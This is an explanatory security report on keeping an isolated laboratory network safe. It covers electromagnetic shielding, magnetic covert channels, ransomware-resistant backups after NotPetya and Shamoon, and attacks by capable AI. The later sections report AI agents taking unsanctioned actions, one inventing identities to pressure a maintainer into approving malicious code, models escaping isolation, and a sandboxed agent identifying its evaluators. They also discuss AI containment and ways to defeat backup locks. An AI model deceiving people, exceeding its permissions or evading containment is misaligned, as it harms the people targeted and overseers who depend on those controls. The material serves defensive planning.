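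The equipment's emissions must be about 61 dB below the civilian interference limit to keep the signal no stronger than the noise. A room with 60 dB of shielding is therefore roughly enough for ordinary office equipment. An antenna 30 centimetres from the room instead of 30 metres would be 100 times closer, so the room would need another 40 dB. The total of 100 dB matches the NSA's specification for shielded rooms.

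Wiring needs separate attention because a cable carrying secrets can induce a faint copy of them in a neighbouring cable that leads outside. American rules call equipment and wires red if they carry unencrypted secrets, and black if they carry only encrypted or unclassified data. A US military checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways sets a minimum gap of 5 centimetres between red and black cables, or 15 if they run in parallel for more than 30 metres, unless metal conduit separates them. Red equipment must be at least 1 metre from black lines that connect to radio transmitters, according to STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025). The military handbook *MIL-HDBK-232A* warns that a building with correctly separated wiring can still leak in other ways.

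### Why slow magnetic fields pass through metal

Radio waves penetrate only a thin layer of metal. The skin depth, δ, is the depth at which the field has fallen to about 37% of its strength at the surface, a loss of 8.7 dB:

δ = √(ρ / πfμ)

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, μ is its magnetic permeability, and f is the frequency. In copper, the skin depth at 324 megahertz, the frequency used to train Deep-TEMPEST, is about 0.0036 millimetres. A sheet 1 millimetre thick is more than 270 skin depths, so practically nothing gets through the metal itself. At 20 hertz the skin depth is about 15 millimetres, and the same sheet absorbs only about 0.6 dB.

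Malware can send signals through metal shielding using slowly changing magnetic fields. In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) switched a processor between heavy work and idling a few times a second, which varied the current in its power wires and the magnetic field around them. They calculated that closed metal boxes with walls up to 3 millimetres thick would weaken such fields by at most 5 dB, leaving more than half the field strength. With the computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio, a sensor 1 metre away detected a 4.7-hertz signal 4.8 dB above the noise.

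The channel is slow. In separate data tests, three computers sent 1 bit a second over 1 metre with error rates of 0 to 20%. At 40 bits a second, error rates reached 20–30% at a distance of only 20 centimetres.

*MAGNETO* (2018) used a phone's magnetic sensor, normally its compass, as the receiver. The phone received 0.2 bits a second from 12.5 centimetres away, with a 10% error rate. With the phone 7 centimetres from the computer, putting it in a Faraday bag reduced the signal-to-noise ratio only from 7.2 to 5.6 dB. The laboratory's phone ban should therefore cover phones in shielded bags.

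Distance protects against these signals better than copper does. A magnetic field from a small source weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance reduces the signal by 18 dB, compared with 6 dB for radio. Moving the ODINI sensor from 1 metre to 2 would have put the signal about 13 dB below the noise. A few metres of controlled space around the cage is therefore valuable. Some magnetic alloys also block slowly changing fields, but a room lined with them is expensive and weighs several tons.

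### How protection fails in use

A shield needs openings for people, air, power and data, and each can let signals out. When the United States installed shielded rooms at its overseas posts, the staff disliked them, called them "meat lockers" and sometimes left the doors open.

Even a small gap weakens shielding. By a common engineering rule, a slit of length L limits the shielding at wavelength λ to about 20 log₁₀(λ/2L) dB. At 324 megahertz the wavelength is 93 centimetres, so a 1-centimetre gap in a door seal could reduce a room's shielding from 100 dB to about 33 dB.

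A metal cable through the wall can carry signals past the shield unless it has a filter. Staff who add a telephone line or bypass a faulty filter can undo the protection even when the door is shut. Optical fibre carries no electrical signals, so it is a better choice for data.

Repairs can also cause leaks. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) reports no significant emission from an intact USB cable but much stronger emission after a repair. In Germany, BSI approves a computer, screen, keyboard and mouse as one set. Changing any of them creates an untested set, which generally has no approval.

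To test a room, engineers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, then compare the signal with a reading taken without the wall. They should repeat this around the door, vents and cable entries at several frequencies, including low ones if magnetic leaks matter. The owner should have the room retested after any change to a door, cable or filter, and also at fixed intervals because seals wear out.

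A standard spectrum analyser, which displays radio emissions, isn't enough to test equipment for leaking signals. Kuhn points out that an eavesdropper can recover signals the analyser doesn't show by averaging repeated pictures. Testers can do the same. Averaging 1,024 pictures, which takes about 17 seconds at 60 a second, improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 30 dB.

Van Eck estimated that protection could double or triple the price of a screen. If an ordinary computer cost 1,000 dollars and a protected one 3,000, to use invented prices, buying protected versions of all 60 of the laboratory's computers would add 120,000 dollars to the bill. Buying them only for the five that hold the most valuable keys would add 10,000, so the owner should first decide which computers need protection.

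Governments don't seem to have settled this question either. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a US federal audit, called for better evaluations of which countermeasures were needed. Senator Wyden's office (2026) released a Congressional Research Service memo that found no public evidence of a uniform federal policy. According to the memo, attackers rarely need to exploit leaking signals because ordinary hacking works so well, but that is less reassuring for owners of isolated networks, which are harder to hack by ordinary means.

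### What a more intelligent listener can gain

A screen sends the same picture repeatedly until something on it changes. Adding N copies together improves a listener's signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log₁₀ N dB, because the picture builds up faster than the random noise. The table assumes 60 pictures a second and perfectly aligned copies.

| Time the screen stays unchanged | Copies | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
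| about half a second | 32 | 15 dB |
| 1 minute | 3,600 | 36 dB |
| 1 hour | 216,000 | 53 dB |

Kuhn's figure of 60 dB for a shielded room assumes that the eavesdropper averages only 32 copies of the screen's signal. An eavesdropper who kept an hour of copies aligned would gain another 38 dB, so the room would need about 98 dB of shielding to give the same protection at 30 metres. Recovering a 100 dB loss by averaging alone would take 10 billion copies, and the screen would have to stay unchanged for more than five years. The laboratory can limit the gain from averaging by having its screens switch off after a minute without use.

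Adding antennas improves an eavesdropper's reception only slowly. Kuhn estimates that doubling their number adds 2.5 to 2.8 dB. Moving ten times further away loses 20 dB, so an eavesdropper would need more than 100 antennas in place of one to make up the loss, and somebody would probably notice that many.

Malware can leak data over a weaker signal than a screen can, because it can repeat a short secret in a form designed for weak signals. Noise still limits how much any listener can recover in a given time. By Shannon's formula, a signal that reaches the listener 100 dB below the noise, across a bandwidth of 50 megahertz, can deliver at most 0.007 bits a second, so a 256-bit key would take at least about 10 hours. At 120 dB below the noise, the same key would take at least 41 days. If the laboratory replaced the key every month, even a perfect listener could not receive all of it before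 it changed.

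## Keeping backups that survive destructive malware

Shielding keeps secrets from leaking out of the laboratory, but it would not stop malware that arrived on a drive from wiping all 60 computers. To recover, the staff would need a copy of their data that the malware could not reach.

Isolation suits backups better than working networks, which have to run all day and take in new files. A backup needs a connection only when staff are writing or restoring it. At 100 megabytes a second, copying the laboratory's terabyte takes about 2.8 hours, so a drive used once a week can spend 98% of its time unplugged in a safe, where malware can't erase it. As long as the copy is sound, an attacker who can't reach the drive can stop the laboratory's work for a while but can't make the loss permanent.

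### Maersk's missing directory

In June 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya spread through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, after Russian military hackers took over the servers that sent out its updates. It hit the shipping company Maersk through one computer in Odessa. A finance executive there had asked for the program, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). The malware displayed a ransom demand, but no key existed to restore the files.

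NotPetya spread inside a network mainly by exploiting a flaw in Windows and by reading passwords from an infected computer's memory and using them to log in to others. Maersk had installed the patch for the flaw, its technology chief, Adam Banks, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. But the day before the attack, an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged in to the machine that ran M.E.Doc, and the malware stole that login. Within seven minutes it had infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers.

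Maersk's staff soon found backups of almost all the individual servers, three to seven days old, but none of the domain controllers, which hold the directory of users and machines and control who may log in to what. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, and each constantly copied its data to the others, so any one could replace the rest. That protects well against a fire or a broken disk, but NotPetya wiped all the connected controllers at once. It also infected the server that held the index of the backups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

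After calling hundreds of administrators, the recovery team found one intact domain controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Sending its several hundred gigabytes of data to London over the office's internet link would have taken days, and nobody there had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed a drive with the data to a colleague, who took it to London.

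That account comes from WIRED, which relied largely on anonymous staff. Banks puts the power cut in Lagos, Nigeria, and says the company's jet collected the drive. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, also names Lagos in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. The handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. In all three accounts, a power cut saved the directory.

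"We were lucky," Powell said in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. The odds can be roughly estimated. If each of the 150 controllers were disconnected at random for two days a year, the chance that at least one was offline during the attack would be 1 − (363/365)^150, or about 56%. If each were disconnected for only two hours a year, the chance would be about 3%, whereas a backup on a drive kept in a safe would certainly have been offline.

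Even with the surviving copy, Maersk took nine days to restore the directory. Powell thinks a company should aim for 24 hours, because it can't repair much else until people and machines can log in. Banks estimates that the Lagos copy saved up to four weeks.

### Saudi Aramco

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, by the company's count. Chris Kubecka, a consultant Aramco hired afterwards, puts the number at 35,000. She said on the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that the malware had also destroyed Windows backup servers. The staff directory was also on the network, so employees couldn't look up whom to call.

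Aramco said it had restored its main internal network by 27 August, according to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012). In CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), Kubecka says the company needed five months to bring its systems back. Both may be right, since restoring the network is only the first part of a recovery. She also says Aramco sent representatives to factories in Southeast Asia to buy 50,000 hard drives. Aramco did not respond to CNNMoney's request to confirm her account.

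Oil production continued, though this is weak evidence that isolation works. Aramco credited its isolated production networks, but Kubecka describes a network with few internal barriers that connected office and industrial systems. If so, the wells may have kept running mainly because Shamoon attacked Windows computers and its makers had not aimed it at industrial equipment.

The following year, the FBI discussed a similar attack with five companies for its report *Potential Impacts of a Data-Destruction Malware Attack on a US Critical Infrastructure* (2013). Many companies had replaced tape with off-site disks that stayed connected to the network, and the FBI saw a strong possibility that malware would delete those backups too. If the same login reaches both on-site and off-site backups, the off-site ones are no safer from malware.

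### How often attackers reach backups

Attackers frequently try to encrypt or erase backups, according to *IT Backup* (2025), a guide from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. In *Offline backups in an online world*, James L writes that Britain's NCSC has seen numerous incidents in which ransomware encrypted connected backup drives. Neither source gives a rate, and the percentages in circulation mostly come from companies that sell backup or recovery services.

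The most detailed recent figures come from one of these companies, Fenix24, which drew on more than 500 recoveries from ransomware. *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% of Fenix24's clients had tied their backup systems to the directory that the attackers seized. Where backups survived largely intact, 38% still couldn't support the recovery. Some were too old or already corrupt, and others would have taken longer to restore than rebuilding the systems. These figures probably overstate the problem for businesses in general, because a company whose backups work has less reason to hire a recovery firm.

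A survey of 700 IT decision-makers for Object First, which sells backup storage, found that 39% of organisations hit by ransomware had recovered at least three-quarters of their data. The figure in an earlier survey was 57%, according to Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware* (2026). The survey relies on what respondents remember and choose to admit, and Object First has a commercial interest in results that show poor recovery.

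### Unplugged or locked

An offline backup is kept on storage that staff connect to a network only while they write or read the backup. An immutable backup may stay connected, but the storage system blocks changes and deletion until a set date. The table compares how well the two resist a remote attacker.

| What the attacker controls | Offline copy | Immutable copy |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary user's account | safe | safe |
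| the storage administrator's account | safe | safe only if administrators can't lift the lock |
| the storage system's clock | safe | at risk if the lock trusts that clock |
| the storage system's firmware | safe until someone connects it | at risk |

Some systems let a senior administrator lift a lock early in case someone locks the wrong data, but an attacker who steals that administrator's login can lift it too. The lock also depends on the date, so an attacker who moves the clock forward by 31 days may make a 30-day lock appear to have expired. Buyers should ask whether anyone can set the clock remotely. Altered firmware could ignore the lock, because the firmware carries out the commands to write and erase. ANSSI notes that some products enforce the lock in application code and others in the disk hardware, and that their robustness varies. Fenix24 found backups labelled immutable on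 hardware that couldn't enforce immutability.

A time lock works every night, including during holidays, without anyone having to remember it. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security checklists, calls offline backups very difficult to automate, because someone has to remove each copy by hand. An owner whose staff often forget to unplug the drive may well be safer with a lock.

James L argues that cloud storage gives the same confidence as an unplugged drive if it refuses all connections when no backup is running. This overstates the protection against a more intelligent attacker, who might find a flaw in the provider's software and turn the connection back on. ANSSI considers offline copies more robust than locked online ones, but accepts frequent locked copies combined with less frequent offline ones as a compromise. This combination seems right for the laboratory.

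### A routine for the laboratory

The traditional "3-2-1" rule calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of device, with one copy off site. James L points out that an owner can follow this rule without keeping any copy offline, but ANSSI's version requires an offline copy.

The laboratory could make a locked copy every night on a server inside the isolated network. Once a week, staff would also copy everything to one of three drives, A, B and C, in turn. They should take only one drive out of the safe at a time. If malware strikes while drive B is connected, the copies on A and C survive, and the newer copy is a week old.

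Malware on the backup server could defeat this rotation by damaging drive A in the first week, B in the second and C in the third, while making each backup look normal, and then wiping the network in the fourth. To guard against this, staff should also burn the data to write-once discs every three months. Ten discs of 100 gigabytes hold the whole terabyte. Malware can spoil discs burned after it arrives, but it can't alter earlier ones. Staff can store the discs in another building in case of fire and bring them back only for a restore, so the discs add no routine transfers into the network.

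The backup server needs its own accounts, separate from the directory that the other computers use. At Maersk, one stolen login gave access to almost everything. ANSSI also recommends that the backup server start every backup connection, so the firewall can block connections from the computers being backed up.

A more intelligent attacker can't reach into the safe, so it might try to get staff to open it. For example, it could send a convincing warning that a fault has damaged the backups and all of them must be checked today. Two people should hold different keys to the safe, and both should know not to connect a second drive until the first is back inside, whatever a message tells them.

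The safe should also hold what people need to use the backups, including the index, the software installers and a printed list of phone numbers. Maersk lost its index and Aramco lost its contact list because each was stored on the network it was meant to help restore.

A restore drill tests whether the backups work. Every three months, staff should use them to rebuild a few systems on spare computers disconnected from the network. They should also check 300 randomly chosen files against fingerprints that were recorded when the files were saved and stored offline. If malware has silently damaged 1% of the files, the chance that the sample includes at least one damaged file is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

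### How long a restore takes

The minimum time to restore data from a backup is the size of the data divided by the transfer speed. A company restoring 200 terabytes at 1 gigabyte a second would need at least 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

| Speed | Laboratory, 1 terabyte | Company, 200 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 23 days |
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 2.3 days |
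| 10 gigabytes a second | under 2 minutes | 5.6 hours |

A restore can go no faster than the slowest part of the path the data takes. In 38% of Fenix24's cases, the network couldn't move data fast enough for a recovery. In 82%, the client ran short of storage, because restoring onto the old disks would have destroyed evidence of the attack. The laboratory should keep enough empty disks to hold a full restore, rather than buy them during a crisis as Aramco did.

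The company also needs working machines to copy the data to. Fenix24's clients spent about a fifth of the first two days getting one trustworthy login system running, then at least three more days getting a minimal set of systems working. If copying can't begin until those three days are over, the total rises from 2.3 days to more than five.

Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to its chairman, quoted in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. In Copenhagen, staff lined up laptops 20 at a time on canteen tables and went along the rows with USB drives. If each batch took two hours, a figure invented for illustration, the laboratory's 60 computers would take six hours. Maersk's full recovery took much longer than ten days. WIRED reports that some staff worked day and night for close to two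 months, and Banks says the business was not fully back online for three months.

Only four of Fenix24's more than 800 clients came close to their recovery targets of 24 to 48 hours, and only for part of their operations. An owner should therefore time a full recovery drill before promising when systems will be back.

### Stolen data and old intruders

*New 'GigaWiper' Malware Combines Espionage & Destructive Capabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Microsoft warning about malware that can spy quietly and then wipe the computer. A victim with complete backups could restore the files, but the attacker would still have copies.

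Backups can make theft easier. A thief would need 167 years to smuggle out the laboratory's terabyte on its monthly drives, but one backup drive holds all of it and fits in a pocket. Staff should encrypt every copy and keep the decryption keys in a different safe from the drives.

Backups made after a break-in may also preserve the intruder's access. Hackers entered a Ukrainian grain company's network in July 2025 and wiped its data in September (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*). ANSSI gives an example schedule that keeps daily backups for 15 days, monthly ones for a year and annual ones for five years. On that schedule, every daily copy would date from after the break-in, but some monthly copies would be older. Some monthly copies would also have predated the Aramco break-in, because the attackers had been inside only since April or May. In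 Operation Highland, Velvet Ant stayed for nearly ten years, longer than even the annual copies would have been kept.

When no copy is old enough, ANSSI advises restoring programs, settings and data separately. Staff reinstall the programs from supplier-signed installers, check the settings, and scan the data before restoring it. The FBI warns that analysts may have to finish studying the malware before they know what to look for, which adds to the downtime. Scanning also won't detect incorrect values in the data. If malware has been changing measurements by 1 or 2% for a year, staff can recover the true values only from a copy made before the changes began or by measuring again.

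## Judging the isolation against a more intelligent attacker

A backup disc in a locked safe is as hard to reach for the most intelligent attacker imaginable as for an ordinary hacker. But the strength of most of the laboratory's other protections depends at least partly on what the attacker can figure out. To judge them, the owner needs to know how capable attackers' AI already is and which steps of an attack better AI would make easier.

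### How well AI attacks networks it can reach

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, puts the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). That figure mostly measures skill at exploiting known flaws. The gain in finding new ones is less clear, because companies also spent far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

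The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, called Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial site. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed the industrial one, where it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

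A success rate of three in ten would be enough for an attacker with a live connection, because ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). But these tests start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and the simulations have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results are good evidence of what could happen if the laboratory's surveyors missed a cable, but they don't show that a model can cross an air gap.

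People still miss such links. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The Record reports that OpenAI's models, working as agents, got past software-enforced isolation in 2026.

An owner can't rely on the models' remaining weaknesses to last. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it tested beat that trend. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from results by METR, a non-profit that measures AI on software tasks. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, but if the 4.7-month rate continued, the task length would double almost 13 times during the life of a network built to last five years.

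### Which steps get easier

As attackers become more intelligent, finding and exploiting flaws gets easier first. Isolated computers are good targets because their owners patch them late. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. The laboratory holds most updates for a month, so an attacker could have an exploit weeks before staff install the fix. The Firefox exploits need someone to open a malicious page, and nobody browses the web on an isolated computer, but an imported file might serve the same purpose. The owner should assume that malware, once inside, can take over any computer it can reach, although the flaws it exploits don't help it cross the air gap.

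Reliable code matters more against an isolated target than a connected one, because the attacker can't watch an attack fail and correct it. If a payload has to complete 20 steps and one mistake ends the attack, it succeeds 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and 90% of the time when each step is 99.5% reliable. But programming skill doesn't supply the facts about the site that an outsider lacks.

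Persuasion is harder to measure. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with various models, deliberately leaving internet access on. In 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and then, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

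One failed attempt is little evidence of how often such pressure would work. AISI thought the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. In role-plays, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and often persuaded the person playing its gatekeeper to release it, according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024). But those gatekeepers had agreed to a conversation, while the laboratory's staff can hang up and ring back. Under a two-person rule, an attacker also has to persuade two people who can talk to each other in person.

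Greater intelligence probably helps an attacker most against suppliers, whose computers are not isolated. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. In the July exercise, another OpenAI model looked for a way into the simulated network from outside and, according to OpenAI, tried to find out whether a machine inside was checking an update service. No machine at the laboratory does this, but people there fetch updates, so an attacker reasoning the same way would target the supplier.

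AI also makes it easier to sustain long infiltration efforts. The person or group behind the xz backdoor spent more than two years earning one project's trust. If an AI ran 100 such false contributors and each had a 2% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87%. The laboratory can do little to lower that chance except use fewer suppliers and components.

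The hardest step to assess comes after delivery, when the malware has to work without its maker. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users of Mythos-class models still relied on people to direct the work and check the results. That was in May, and newer models need less help. An attacker could also avoid the problem by building the ability to make decisions into the malware.

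### Malware that investigates for itself

GoldenDealer had to cross the air gap three times before it could run a program chosen for a particular isolated computer, because the attackers first needed a description of that computer. Malware with its own language model could examine the computer, choose a target and write the code there, so it would need to cross only once. This is the most serious new threat to an air gap, because much of the protection the laboratory gets from making only 30 imports and five exports a month comes from slowing each exchange.

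The documented examples so far use an existing AI model instead of including one in the malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that it linked to Russian military hackers. LameHug sent written requests to a model hosted on the internet and ran the commands it received, which collected system details and documents. On an isolated computer it would have received no answer. A month later, altered versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, instructed AI assistants already installed on programmers' computers to search for passwords and keys.

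PromptLock, which ESET reported in August 2025, came closer to the kind of attack that threatens an isolated network. It used gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, to write scripts that inspected files and decided which to copy or encrypt. It turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. The program didn't contain the model and had to reach a computer that was running it. In principle that computer could be on the isolated network, so the method doesn't need the internet.

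Malware that brings its own model needs room for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Each billion weights takes up half a gigabyte at 4 bits per weight, a common compressed format. The table assumes that an attacker can hide 100 megabytes in each of the laboratory's 30 monthly imports.

| Size of model | Storage | Typical hardware | Time to smuggle in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion weights | 10 GB | good laptop with 16 GB of memory | 3 months |
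| 120 billion | 60 GB | one data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB | 20 months |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | seven or more such processors | 14 years |

An attacker could therefore smuggle in a small model, but not a large one unless staff accept very large files without question. A drive that nobody inspects could carry the small model in on a single trip.

An AI model runs slowly on ordinary equipment. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, for each attempt at its simulated networks. A laptop processing 20 tokens a second would need 58 days to get through them. Models read faster than they write, so the real time would be shorter, and a spy may not mind waiting. But a computer that works at full load for weeks gets hot and slow. In Japan, a slow computer led to the discovery of malware on the army's drives.

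The attacker also needs a copy of the model's weights. The strongest models run only on their makers' servers, so malware can't carry them unless someone steals the weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. These figures are for the leading open models, many of which are too large for an office computer. Smaller models are further behind, but the owner of a network meant to last ten years should expect a laptop-sized model to match the 2026 leaders within the network's lifetime.

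Some isolated networks will already contain an AI model that an attacker can use. Organisations with secret files may want downloadable models because they can run them privately, and malware could then use the laboratory's own model and graphics processors. Rob Hughes of RSA told Muncaster that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI agents faster than they can govern them, and that each agent is another account with privileged access. The laboratory should decide which people and programs may use its model, record every request on separate equipment, and give the model no administrator rights.

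Malware with a model could also learn a surprising amount from its surroundings. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute and worked out an employee's full name from a username in a settings file. It also reconstructed a history of the institute's research from a list of more than 1,000 model names. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent kept finding more. It had access to some internal services and later connected to outside ones, so it would have learned less on an air-gapped computer.

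This makes an outsider's ignorance of the site less of a protection, because the malware can read many of the settings itself. Some facts aren't stored on any computer, such as which alarm the night shift ignores. The malware could experiment to learn them, but an experiment on a cooling pump, for example, would have effects that staff could see.

Decoys make it risky for malware to explore an isolated network. The owner can create accounts, files and machines that nobody has a reason to touch, and set an alarm to sound when anything does. If one in ten things the malware might try is a decoy, and it can't tell which, its chance of making 20 tries without hitting one is about 12% (0.9^20). More intelligent malware would spot careless decoys, so staff should make them closely resemble real accounts, files and machines. A list of approved programs, the log of file sizes and a limit on what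 each computer may contact also help, but all three rely on software and may fail if malware has taken over the machine that enforces them.

### Channels nobody has thought of

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a designer who isolates an AI can remove only the means of communication they think of, and a more intelligent AI may think of others. His example is a computer without a radio that generates radio waves by moving electrons around its own circuits. A metal enclosure might block them, but the example shows how easily people overlook a channel. According to John Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom concluded that physical isolation is useful but could give its owner a false sense of security.

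A real experiment had already produced something similar, though its circuits received radio signals rather than sending them. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. A computer connected ten transistors through programmable switches, measured the output, and kept and varied the better arrangements, much as natural selection does. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because otherwise the search never got started. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

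Nobody had designed a radio or intended the search to find one. Other circuits in the series depended on nearby equipment. One stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope they were measuring it with, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. If blind trial and error can find such effects, deliberate reasoning could presumably find more.

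The experiment is weaker evidence for what malware could do at a distance. The search could rewire the circuit and test each version on the real hardware in a fraction of a second. Malware can't rearrange an office computer's transistors, and malware delivered on a disc gets no feedback about what a receiver outside picks up. The evolved circuits were also fragile. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%, and the circuits didn't oscillate in simulation. An attacker who practised on a copy of the laboratory's computer might therefore find a trick that fails on the real one.

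People who are less worried reply that even a channel nobody has thought of must obey physics. A signal needs energy, it weakens with distance, and noise limits how much data it can carry. The covert channels that researchers have built from fans, cables and memory fit Shannon's formula, even though each surprised somebody. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses these limits to design a sealed room. An operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two near-vacuums, two concrete walls and a metal cage, while a machine adds enough random noise to mask any signal across a finite band of frequencies. Because the design relies on limiting energy, it doesn't require a list of every method an AI could use within that band.

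The best objection to this is that an AI could discover new physical laws and use them to send a message, a possibility *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* mentions. No experiment can exclude that completely, but it is a remote danger compared with a contractor's laptop. The new effect would have to occur in an ordinary computer, at ordinary temperatures and energies, where physicists and engineers have tested existing theory for decades without noticing it. It would also need a receiver outside that responds to it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) likewise treats improvised radios and exotic physics as less pressing than known kinds of software flaw.

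Another objection comes from computing theory. Abeliuk, Rahwan and their co-authors (2016) argued that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would cause harm. Suppose such a procedure existed. For any program P, one could write a second program that runs P and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm only if P eventually finishes, so the procedure would also decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

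That argument is sound when applied to an owner who wants to inspect programs and run only the safe ones, and it is a good reason not to trust a scanner completely. It does not apply to a missing wire or a data diode, because both work without anyone predicting what a program will do.

Bostrom's doubt remains strongest where the defender relies on a list of known channels. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson illustrated this difficulty with a customer who uses a program on confidential data and then has to pay the program's owner. The program could hide the data in the bill. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) explains that guaranteeing that no data leaks requires finding and removing every channel. Its remedy for the bill is to let the customer write it and the program's owner only accept or reject it, though each answer can still carry one bit. Lampson suspected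 that a complete guarantee might be impossible for even moderately complicated systems.

The laboratory should therefore prefer protections that don't depend on a complete list of the ways data could leak. Distance weakens many kinds of signal, including ones nobody has discovered. A computer that is switched off and disconnected from power can't transmit by any method that needs its processor. Replacing keys regularly limits what an attacker could gain through a slow, unknown channel. Blocking ultrasound is also worthwhile in some rooms, but it stops only one kind of signal.

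### Isolating the weights of AI models

AI companies have their own reason to isolate computers, which is to prevent the theft of model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Weights stolen from a leading company would also remove the six-to-seven-month delay before malware can carry a model as strong as that company's. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied how thieves could take weights and how to stop them. According to *Guillotine* (2025), the study defined five increasingly strict security levels.

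To defend against the most capable states, RAND recommended completely isolated networks for training and research. It also recommended physical limits on how fast data can leave any device or network that holds a model's weights, and special hardware that lets customers use the model without exposing the weights.

Limiting the speed of the outgoing link protects weights unusually well because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, the same as the laboratory's files. To make copying it take at least two years, the owner would have to keep the link below about 127,000 bits a second. By then the model would be well behind the newest ones. A thief could halve the time by compressing the weights to 4 bits each, so the owner should set the limit at half that speed or lower. At half that speed, about 8,000 characters of text could leave each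 second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for millions of customers, so the copies that serve customers need other protection.

Such a limit does not protect short secrets. A 256-bit key would take a few thousandths of a second to send, and a page of notes about how the company trained the model would take less than a second.

*Guillotine* points out that RAND's study concerned theft, which differs from confining a malicious model. Such a model starts inside the isolated network, on powerful hardware, so it doesn't need to smuggle anything in. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* adds that disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't stop it from interfering with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware it runs on. The owner should keep the monitoring records on equipment the model can write to only through a one-way link. The test machines shouldn't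 later be moved to a connected network, since altered firmware could survive an ordinary wipe.
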